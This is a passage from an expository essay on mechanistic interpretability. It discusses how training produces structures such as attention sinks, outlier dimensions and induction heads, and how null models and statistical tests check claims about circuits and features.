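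In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she explained why interventions on a finished model aren't enough either. Shutting off a neuron may ruin the model's French only because the neuron interacts strongly with everything else. She suggests two other kinds of evidence. If a structure is responsible for an ability, both should appear at about the same time in training. They should also vary together across models trained from different random starting points. Similar timing is fairly weak evidence, since a model learns many things at once, but variation across models is harder to dismiss.

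Saphra's example of a misleading structure is the selective neuron in image classifiers. She says that performance improves when researchers prevent such neurons from developing, which goes a little further than Leavitt and Morcos's mixed results. Still, their experiments support her point that a network may have a conspicuous structure it did not need.

### Neurons that share features by accident

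The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated features is that sharing neurons lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that sharing can also arise by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

They studied a small network that has to reproduce n features using m neurons, where m is at least n. Only one feature is present at a time, and a penalty discourages neurons from being active. The weights start out random, so each feature begins with a slightly stronger link to one neuron than to the others. If w_ik is the weight between feature i and neuron k, and ‖w_i‖ is the overall size of that feature's weights, then before features start to interfere with one another

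d|w_ik|/dt = (1 − ‖w_i‖²) × (|w_ik| − θ)

The threshold θ is λ/(1 − ‖w_i‖²), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Weights above the threshold grow and weights below it shrink. The threshold rises during training until only the largest weight is left. A neuron that starts with a slightly larger weight than the others therefore ends up representing the feature alone.

In a network with n features and m neurons, two features have their strongest initial weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and there are about n²/2 pairs of features. In half of these collisions the two weights have opposite signs, so the features don't interfere with each other and training leaves both in place. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about n²/(4m). With 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons if there are 256 neurons, and still 4 if there are 4,096. The counts in the trained networks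 closely matched this formula.

Sharing a neuron does not reduce the error in this network, and it is harmless only because two features never occur together. If they did, their opposite signals would cancel out, and the resulting error would push training to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues think their assumption is fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, but no one knows how many neurons in a large language model are shared for this reason.

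In another experiment, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gave neurons a negative bias at the start of training, which made them harder to activate. The networks ended up with mostly single-purpose neurons and performed the task as well as before, so sharing neurons between concepts had not been necessary in those networks. Some of the sharing that researchers measure in language models may not be real. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron can seem to respond to unrelated concepts when it is responding to one word with several meanings, such as "bank".

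### Outliers made by the optimiser

In most transformers, a few dimensions of the residual stream have far larger values than the rest, whatever the text. These outlier dimensions seemed vital in tests on trained models. *BERT Busters* (2021) disabled them by changing less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters, and performance dropped sharply. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) added a control and found that disabling randomly chosen dimensions did not have this effect.

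Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, traced the outliers to the optimiser, the rule that sets how much each parameter changes at each training step. The popular optimiser Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and uses them to scale that parameter's changes. Because Adam treats each parameter separately, it gives the individual dimensions of the residual stream a special status they would not otherwise have. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) credits an earlier version of this hypothesis to Elhage and colleagues.

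Kaul and colleagues measured outliers by kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / [average of (x − μ)²]²

Here x is a value in the residual stream and μ is the mean. A normal distribution scores 3, and extreme values raise the score. Small GPT-2 models trained with Adam scored 140. Models trained with RMSProp, which like Adam scales each parameter's updates separately, scored 70, and models trained with plain gradient descent scored about 3. This comparison is not conclusive, because plain gradient descent also produced the worst models, and badly trained models may not have developed outliers yet.

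The researchers therefore built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients first, so that its running averages no longer line up with the model's dimensions. Models trained this way had no outliers and performed just as well. This is strong evidence that outliers are a by-product of training, rather than something training produces because it helps the model.

A useless by-product of training may become vital to a finished model if the rest of the network adjusts to it while learning. Outliers may have become vital in this way, much as other proteins came to depend on Doolittle and Brunet's chaperone proteins after the chaperones existed. None of these studies shows in a single model both that the outliers are a by-product and that they are vital, and *BERT Busters* found that the damage from disabling them varied between models. *S2D* (2026) argues that the directions in which the outliers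 lie carry meaningful information, while their extreme size is an artefact of the optimiser, so disabling an outlier removes the information along with the artefact.

### Two ways to add on a clock

A by-product can be useful. Training may also settle on one of several equally good methods for reasons unrelated to how well the method works. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add as people do on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1, but with 59 numbers instead of 12.

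Earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that such a network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. It requires multiplication, which attention can supply. They found that other networks use what they call the pizza algorithm. These networks also place the numbers around a circle, but then take the point midway between the two inputs and work out which slice of the circle it falls in. That needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. For inputs a and b, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

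clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The constant w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the pizza score shrinks when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. The researchers used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. When they isolated one circle at a time in a network with its attention held constant, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

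They then varied how much of its normal attention each network could use. With little attention the networks learned the pizza algorithm, and with more they switched fairly sharply to the clock. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock. All the networks compared got every test problem right, so success at addition can't explain why a network has the clock, only why it has some method that works. Similarly, selection explains why *Cerion* snails have thick white shells but not how each island's snails came to make them. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clean circles.

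One of the pizza networks also contained a possible vestige. Each of its three main circles had a companion that worked best on exactly the pairs that the main circle handled worst. But the companions alone got only 16.7% of problems right, and the researchers say they contribute little to the final answers. The researchers conjecture that the companions formed early to make up for the main circles' weakness, and that training later pruned their connections. This is plausible, but the researchers did not confirm it with checkpoints. It is also unclear how much the companions contribute now, because the paper gives the accuracy of the three main circles as 99.7% in one place and that of three circles as 91.4% in another.

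### The dispute over attention sinks

Large language models direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, which is often a marker of where the text begins. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the first token in a typical prompt. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The values that heads copy from the sink are very small, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

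One account derives sinks from the softmax formula, which turns match scores s into attention weights:

weight on token j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i)

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so a head that attends to apostrophes must attend to something else when the text contains none. The first token is convenient because it is the only one that every position can attend to.

If this account is right, sinks should disappear when the attention weights no longer have to sum to one. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the attention formula, which lets a head attend to nothing. The first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, and the model performed as well as before. When they kept the original formula but let the first ten tokens all attend to one another, the sink moved to the fifth token. The first token apparently becomes the sink in ordinary models only because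 every token can attend to it.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, ran a better-controlled version of the test. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In small models, 18% of heads had a sink with softmax, compared with 0.4% with a sigmoid function, which weighs each token independently. The sigmoid models also predicted text slightly better. Rescaling the sigmoid weights to sum to one raised the share of heads with a sink to 30%, so that requirement was responsible, not some other property of softmax. In a model with a billion parameters, removing the requirement cut the share from 45% to 2.5%, though the loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07).

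They also gave each head an extra key whose value was fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the output. In 73% of heads, this key replaced the first token as the sink. When they gave the extra key a large value instead, so that attending to it would disturb the output, the sinks returned to the first token. This shows quite directly that heads need a key they can attend to without disturbing the output.

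Barbero and colleagues think that sinks also have a more positive use, which is to help the model keep tokens distinct. Attention mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the model may no longer be able to tell them apart. They prove a limit on how much a change in one token can affect another. To calculate it, they multiply the attention weights along each route through the layers between the two tokens, then add the products. Attention that goes to the sink is not available for these routes, so sinks slow the mixing.

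Their introduction argues that because sinks are widespread and nobody designed them, "they must provide an important mechanism for processing the context". Gould and Lewontin attacked this inference. Outlier dimensions are also widespread and undesigned, yet models trained without them do just as well.

The paper's experiments are more convincing than that argument. In Google's Gemma 7B, the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a sentence and tracked the effects through the model. The change spread much further when they removed the marker at the start of the text. They predicted that models trained on longer texts would have more sinks. Small models trained on 128-token passages had almost none, and models trained on longer passages had many more. They also predicted more sinks in larger models, and found them in 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 73% in the 70-billion-parameter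 version and 78% in the largest.

All three results are open to other readings. Removing the start marker may disturb the model in ways unrelated to mixing, because the marker has always been in its input. The effect of longer texts could equally follow from the softmax account, because a longer text has more irrelevant tokens that must receive little attention when a head has no relevant ones. And Gu and colleagues found clearly more sinks in larger models in only one of five model families. The choice of threshold may partly explain this difference. Barbero and colleagues required 80% of a head's attention in the Llama comparison, whereas by the 30% standard 99% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 already had sinks, which leaves almost no room for an increase with model size.

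The most informative experiment on sinks came from an attempt to improve Alibaba's models. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 6.03 to 5.76.

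The gates seem to serve the purpose that the sink served. Their average value was 0.12, so most were nearly closed most of the time. When the researchers restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1, so that they could never close, the first token kept 45.1% of the attention. Perplexity still improved to 5.90, so some of the benefit of gates is unrelated to sinks.

Barbero and colleagues also claim that sinks are "necessary for effective long-context learning", but the gated models are evidence against this. When extended to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long texts and the ordinary one scored 31.7. The gates may limit mixing too, so the experiment does not show that mixing is harmless. Repeating the "greatest" and "best" test on a gated model would help to settle whether it is.

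A sink could easily be both a by-product and useful. Softmax forces heads to put their attention somewhere, and training directs it to the first token because that does the least harm. Heads that attend to the sink add little to the output, which may also limit mixing between tokens, and the rest of the network may come to rely on this. Similarly, some snails brood their eggs in a space that exists only because the shell coils. If researchers lifted the softmax constraint before training, such a sink would disappear without loss, and another part might take over its job. Removing the sink after training would do damage. There is evidence for both effects. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed start marker, removing the marker after training eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, yet models trained without a fixed marker also reached about 2.7.

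*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) cites a paper whose title calls sinks "provably necessary in softmax transformers". Even if that holds generally, it doesn't favour either side, because we would expect sinks to be necessary under softmax if softmax causes them.

### Intervening on training itself

In the experiments on sinks and outliers, researchers changed a training rule and observed what disappeared. Researchers can also suppress a structure directly during training and see which abilities the model fails to learn without it.

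Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, did this for syntactic attention in BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). BERT learns by filling in missing words, and some of its heads learn to attend to grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. These heads appear suddenly, about 20,000 steps into training, and the model's grammar improves soon afterwards. The timing suggests that the heads help with grammar, but across different random starts, the models with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar, which is a reason for doubt by Saphra's own standard.

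To test the connection, the researchers added a term to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (highest attention weight between two linked words)

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model chooses the acceptable sentence from each pair, so guessing would score 0.50.

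| Treatment of syntactic attention | Prediction error | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Penalising the structure throughout training made the model worse at grammar, which supports the claim that the structure helps the model learn grammar. The researchers call the structure necessary, but the penalised model still scored 0.67 on grammar, well above chance, and they acknowledge that it eventually represents some of what it needs in other ways. The penalty also discourages heads from attending to the most relevant words, so the model loses information as well as the structure. Rewarding the structure did not improve grammar and made predictions much worse.

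Most surprisingly, the brief penalty slightly improved predictions, perhaps because syntactic attention competes early on with another useful strategy. However, the researchers chose its length, 3,000 steps, because it gave the best result of those they tried, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened more precisely. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it. The researchers trained two-layer networks on sequences such as "image A, label 0, image B, label 1, image A", where the right answer is 0. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the networks could not memorise them. For a long time the networks guessed between the two labels, then their accuracy rose abruptly to almost perfect as induction heads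 formed.

Several of the eight heads in the second layer became strong induction heads. Removing the strongest from the finished network lowered performance by a percentage point or two, while removing any of the others made almost no difference. The researchers then retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one of the eight heads switched on, and repeated this for each head. Every head learned the task alone, though more slowly. The extra heads therefore speed up learning but are not needed for it. They need not have formed to serve as backups, because each one can reduce the error while there is still error to reduce. These networks did not use dropout, which Wang and colleagues proposed as the cause of the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, so redundancy can arise without it.

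To explain the abrupt improvement, Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the computation at their ideal values from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. They identified three parts that have to develop together: passing information forward from the previous item, matching the current item to an earlier one, and copying the label. When they fixed two of these, the network learned the third smoothly. A simple model shows why the three parts slow one another down. Suppose the output is the product a × b × c, with all three factors starting near zero. Increasing a barely changes the output until b and c have grown, so all three grow slowly at first and then speed up together.

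The same method explained why some versions of the task take longer to learn. Adding more kinds of image slowed only the matching, and adding more labels slowed only the copying. A researcher who only watched the finished head emerge would have seen the same delay in both cases. These are tiny networks trained on an artificial task, so we need separate evidence to know whether induction heads in large language models form the same way.

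### Gradient descent is not natural selection

Saphra grants that training is not literally evolution, and the differences affect what an origin claim can mean. Natural selection works on a population, whereas gradient descent has a single network and repeatedly adjusts each parameter w by

change in w = −η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η is the size of the step. Optimisers such as Adam modify this rule, but there are still no parents or offspring. Two of the items that Brandon required for a complete explanation of an adaptation, evidence of inheritance and information about how genes move between groups, therefore have no counterpart.

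Mutations also occur whether or not they would be useful, and selection can favour only variants that exist. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, without trying the alternatives. This makes it more plausible that a given part of a network helped reduce error at some point. But the calculation covers only small changes from the network's current state. Like selection, gradient descent cannot build something now because it will be useful later, as the slow start of the induction heads illustrates. It also leaves behind structures that the error does not explain, as the by-products of chance and of the optimiser show.

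The most helpful difference between networks and animals is that researchers can rerun a network's training. They can save the network at every stage, return to the same random starting point and change one thing. Biologists can do something similar with simulated evolution, as Clune and colleagues did, or with organisms that breed quickly, but they can't rerun the history of the vertebrate eye. Claims about how a part originated should therefore be easier to test in networks than in animals, and researchers have less excuse for leaving them untested.

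### What "selected for" can mean in training

The phrase "training selected this part for that effect" can have a definite meaning without a population. It holds if three things are true:

- The part had the effect while training was forming or maintaining it.
- The effect reduced the loss during that time.
- Training would not have formed or kept the part if the effect had not reduced the loss.

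This keeps the main idea of a selected-effect function, that the effect explains why the part is there, without requiring ancestors. Checkpoints can provide evidence for the first two conditions. Testing the third generally requires another training run in which the effect no longer helps and as little else as possible has changed.

By this definition, training selected attention sinks because they let a head output almost nothing, since sinks vanish when heads have another way to do that. We don't yet know whether training also selected them because they limit mixing. Training did not select outlier dimensions for their size, because changing the optimiser removes the large values without hurting the model's performance. In Lecomte and colleagues' networks, training selected each neuron's link to each feature, but not the sharing of neurons between features. The pizza network's companion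 circles might meet the definition early in training but not later.

The definition is hard to apply in some cases. A part can have two effects that both reduce the loss, and a new training run then has to cancel one without disturbing the other. A different head may also learn the same function in another run, so researchers should check whether any head of that kind appears, unless they start from identical weights, as Singh and colleagues did.

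Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, which make later heads attend less to a repeated name. Researchers could train the model again from scratch on text without sentences where a repeated name is the wrong continuation. If the same kind of heads still formed, training would not have needed that use to produce them. This is practical for GPT-2 Small because the model is small. Outsiders usually can't do it for the largest commercial models because, as Saphra told Quanta Magazine, companies rarely share checkpoints from the middle of training, and even more rarely give access to more than one training run.

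## Comparing circuits with chance

Retraining a network is a good way to find out why one of its parts formed, but it often takes too much compute. Another check takes less compute and works for many more claims. Researchers run their method on something that cannot contain the mechanism they are looking for, and see whether the result looks just as good. If it does, the original result is no evidence for the mechanism. Biologists did this when they put random DNA into cells.

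### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations. Brain scans measure thousands of spots. If researchers test 10,000 of them and accept any result that chance would produce one time in a thousand, about ten will pass even if the brain is doing nothing. Researchers can correct for this by making the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows, but this analysis did not.

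*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It calls a result a dead salmon if the full analysis still returns an explanation when researchers run it on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found an early case in saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. Some maps still looked sensible after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

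Méloux and colleagues gave a BERT with random weights 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its internal activity and whether each review was positive. Some correlations were nominally significant, but the researchers had deliberately not corrected for multiple tests, and they don't expect these correlations to survive the correction. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the sentiment from the network's activity, and it did better than chance.

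The probe's result may remain significant after correction for multiple tests, because the probe may have found something real. An untrained BERT still gives each word its own fixed set of random numbers, so a probe can learn that the numbers for "awful" go with bad reviews. This information was already in the text, and the untrained network only preserves it.

A fairer test therefore compares the trained network with randomised copies of it. Let T be the method's score on the trained network and T_b its score on copy b, out of B copies:

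p = (1 + number of copies with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the trained network as one of the possible outcomes, so p can never be zero.

In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, Méloux and colleagues compared BERT with 20 randomised copies. Probes on the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not significantly beat probes on the copies at any layer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the trained network significantly beat the copies only at the middle layers. Another experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models, to predict the locations of named places. Predictions from the trained model's final layers were clearly better than those from copies that kept the trained word embeddings but had random layers after them.

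The negative result for sentiment is weaker than it looks. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer fails at the usual threshold of 0.05 if even one copy matches or beats the trained network by chance. With a simple correction for BERT's 12 layers, no layer could pass unless the researchers used at least 239 copies. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers, so it may have learned something about sentiment that this experiment was too small to confirm.

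### Readable features in random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activity of one layer from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then label the features, much as they do for attribution graphs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on copies of the models whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

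A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It then used the label to judge whether the words highlighted in other passages were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the labels were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained network. In a control where a word received new random numbers each time it appeared, the labels were barely better than chance. So random networks produce readable features as long as each word keeps a consistent representation.

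Many of these features respond to a single word or part of a word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". One feature from a randomised network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. The language model labelled this feature as nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. Anyone who read only the label would have concluded that the randomised network had a concept of authority.

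A little algebra shows how the structure of text can survive random weights. Suppose a layer's input x combines a few active features z, so that x = Dz + noise, where the matrix D gives each feature its direction. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The same few features are still present, but in new directions. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which seemed to make activity even sparser in small simulations by Heap and colleagues. The researchers leave open how much each cause contributes to their result.

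The similar scores hid a real difference. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words:

entropy = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word i, so a feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of zero. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in randomised ones. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different words and still had accurate labels. The experiment is therefore evidence against using the average label score to show that a network has learned concepts, but Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

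Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The best of these partly random baselines scored close to ordinary autoencoders on the accuracy of labels (0.87 against 0.90), on recognising concepts such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72), and on changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

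The closest matches for labels and editing came from an autoencoder whose feature directions had to stay near their random starting points. This limit still left plenty of room for learning, because each direction could turn by about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can then reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

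The result for recognising concepts is more worrying. When the directions were random and completely fixed, the best single feature for each concept scored 0.70 at one setting, as high as in an ordinary autoencoder. Among 73,728 features, some will match almost any concept by luck, as some spots in the salmon's brain did.

### Algorithms fitted to random networks

Some researchers go beyond labels and claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test this, they look for where the network stores one of the algorithm's intermediate results. They replace that result with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The result may be spread over many neurons, so they first apply a map that rearranges the layer's activity, make the swap, and then reverse the map. They train the map so that the outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's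 predictions as closely as possible.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, varied how flexible the map could be. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of items and decides whether it is true that either both pairs match or neither does. With a flexible non-linear map, itself a neural network, the best of five runs made the swaps work over 80% of the time in an untrained network, compared with about half the time for guessing.

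For the indirect object task, researchers tested a simple algorithm that checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With flexible maps, the algorithm fit untrained Pythia models of every size almost perfectly, including sizes that never learn the task. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activity, came close to a perfect fit only once the model had been fully trained.

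They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activity in every layer. A flexible enough map can then identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and select activity that makes the network give that answer. The map does the computing, and the network does little more than display the result. Another assumption is that the network already solves the task, so the theorem doesn't cover untrained networks. The evidence about those comes from the experiments.

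Testing the map on new material helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly, which suggests that it depended on the particular names. Restricting the maps to linear ones also helps, but only if networks store information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a large pretrained language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do when trained to repeat sequences. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

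### What an untrained network can rule out

If a trained network and an untrained one get the same score, the text and the network's architecture are enough to produce that score. The trained network may still contain the claimed mechanism, since two networks can have equal scores and very different features. If the trained network does better, training has changed something that affects the score, but that may not be the claimed mechanism, because training changes almost every weight.

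Comparing a circuit with an untrained network is useless for testing faithfulness. An untrained GPT-2 Small would have no consistent preference for "Mary" over "John", so its average logit difference would be close to zero. Almost any circuit inside it would also score close to zero, so it would seem to reproduce the network perfectly. Researchers have to compare a circuit with other parts of the same trained network to find out whether it is special.

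### Three tests of an ideal circuit

The most thorough attempt to do this with formal statistics is by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested six published circuits. Two came from tiny transformers whose weights a program called Tracr had compiled from written instructions, so the correct circuit was known in advance. One reverses a sequence and the other calculates what proportion of its tokens are the letter x. The other four came from trained models:

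- The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues a sequence that has appeared before.
- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.
- The greater-than circuit, in GPT-2 Small, completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.
- The indirect object circuit is the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small.

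Shi and colleagues define a circuit as a set of connections, or edges, between heads and MLP blocks. To switch off an edge, they replace the value it carries with the value it would carry on a similar input with different key words. For the induction circuit, they replace the value with zero.

Their three main tests all start from the null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, and the circuit fails if the data are too unlikely under that hypothesis. The equivalence test compares the circuit with the whole model, one input at a time. An ideal circuit should do better than the model about as often as it does worse, so the null hypothesis is

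|P(circuit scores higher than model) − 1/2| < 0.1

In the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and run the rest of the model. The null hypothesis is that the remainder's score on an input is unrelated to the full model's score on that input, as it should be if the circuit contained everything relevant. The researchers measure how strongly the two sets of scores depend on each other, then shuffle one set many times and count how often shuffling produces a stronger dependence.

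The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. For each edge e in circuit C, the researchers measure how much its removal changes the score on average:

δ(e, C) = average of |score of C − score of C without e|

To estimate how large this change would be for a useless edge, they add a random path to the circuit, assume that the path does nothing useful, and remove one of its new edges. They repeat this 1,000 times for the smaller models and 10,000 times for GPT-2 Small. The null hypothesis is that removing e causes a larger change than removing at least 90% of these random edges. If they reject this hypothesis for any edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested, the circuit is not minimal.

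| Circuit | Equivalence (how often it beats the model) | Independence (p) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence (compiled) | Pass (identical by design) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Proportion of x (compiled) | Pass (identical by design) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |
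| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit. Its main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges can be distinguished from the random ones.

Failing the equivalence test is limited evidence against a circuit, because the test ignores how much the circuit differs from the model. A circuit that was 1% worse than the model on every input would fail, while one that was far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass. The minimality failures are more informative, because the researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the indirect object circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

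Passing results also need careful interpretation, because the null hypothesis favours the circuit and a circuit will therefore tend to pass a test that uses too little data. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often their tests miss a real fault. For the same reason, correcting for the number of edges tested makes the minimality test easier to pass, whereas in the salmon study the correction would have made a discovery harder.

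### Better than a random circuit

Shi and colleagues also tested circuits against the null hypothesis that the candidate is no more faithful than random circuits. A circuit passes only if this hypothesis is rejected. They built 100 random circuits at each of several sizes by adding random paths from input to output. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the edges.

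This is good evidence that the four circuits are not arbitrary collections of parts, but outperforming random circuits is an easy test to pass. If a task needs many edges, a random circuit will probably lack at least one of them, even when it contains most of the model. A poor circuit that includes the essential edges could therefore outperform nearly all random circuits.

The researchers also compared the damage from removing each candidate with that from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing any of the four candidates did more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the model. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, removing the candidate did more damage than removing the entire model. This odd result disappeared when the researchers replaced the removed activity with zeros, so the amount of damage depends partly on what replaces that activity.

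A permutation test makes such comparisons precise. Suppose a candidate circuit has 100 edges. Researchers shuffle the labels "in the circuit" and "not in the circuit" among all the model's edges, which gives a random circuit of the same size, and repeat this 1,000 times. If 10 of the random circuits are at least as faithful as the candidate, then

p = (10 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) = 11/1001 ≈ 0.011

If the researchers had chosen this candidate in advance, it would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But they might have tried 20 candidates and reported the best. If all 20 were no better than random, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would do this well is 1 − (1 − 0.011)²⁰, or about 20%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of attempts, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so the candidate would fail. To pass, it could be matched or beaten by at most one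 of the 1,000, since 2/1001 is about 0.002 and 3/1001 is about 0.003.

The correction works only if the researchers count every attempt, including the prompts, metrics and groupings they abandoned. An automatic search may evaluate thousands of circuits. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) accounts for this by repeating the entire search on data with shuffled labels, using the same shortlists, limits and thresholds. If the search can produce an impressive result from meaningless labels, the shuffled runs will show this. The paper reports p = 0.01 from 99 shuffled runs, the lowest value that 99 runs allow. It adds that this result does not prove that the mechanism is the only possible one or that its description is correct.

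Anthropic's researchers could check their choice of layer in the same way, by choosing the best layer for features unrelated to the prompt and measuring how large its effect usually is.

Another improvement is to compare circuits with baselines that are harder to beat. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines circuits for subject-verb agreement in five Pythia models. Random circuits with the same number of edges scored between 0 and 0.004, so almost any working circuit would beat them. Circuits found for a different task scored up to 0.022 in three of the models, 0.071 in a fourth and 0.173 in the smallest. These circuits are a better comparison because they contain parts that the model uses. In the smallest model, some of a circuit's success may come from parts that are useful for many tasks.

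### Choosing a null model

Each comparison removes some things and keeps others, and so tests a different claim.

| Null model | What stays the same | What a better score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | Architecture and inputs | The method has detected something that training produced |
| Random layers after trained embeddings | Architecture, inputs and word embeddings | The later layers add something to the embeddings |
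| Random circuits of equal size | The trained network and the number of edges | A location claim, that these edges matter more than most |
| Matched neurons or heads | Layer, typical activity and number of components | An effect claim, that the effect is particular to these components |
| Shuffled labels | The network's activity and the mix of labels | The activity is related to the property in question |
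| Full search on shuffled labels | All of the above, and the researchers' choices | The relationship is stronger than the search would find by chance |

Matching the control to the chosen components is important when those components are unusual. Randomly chosen dimensions, for example, were a weak control for the outlier dimensions, because disabling random dimensions removes much less activity. The comparison shows that outliers matter more than typical dimensions, but not whether the harm came from losing particular information or from disturbing the network so much. A matched control would make an equally large change elsewhere. The network motif dispute was also about matching, because random rewiring did not preserve the distances between neurons.

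None of the null models in the table is enough to support a claim about what a circuit computes. Suppose researchers say that a group of heads represents the position of a repeated name. A more important rival than random heads is the possibility that the group represents the name itself. Comparing the group with random heads can't rule this out, because both accounts predict that the group will do better. Wang and colleagues could tell the two accounts apart only because they built sentences in which position and name pointed to different answers.

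## What interventions on a circuit show

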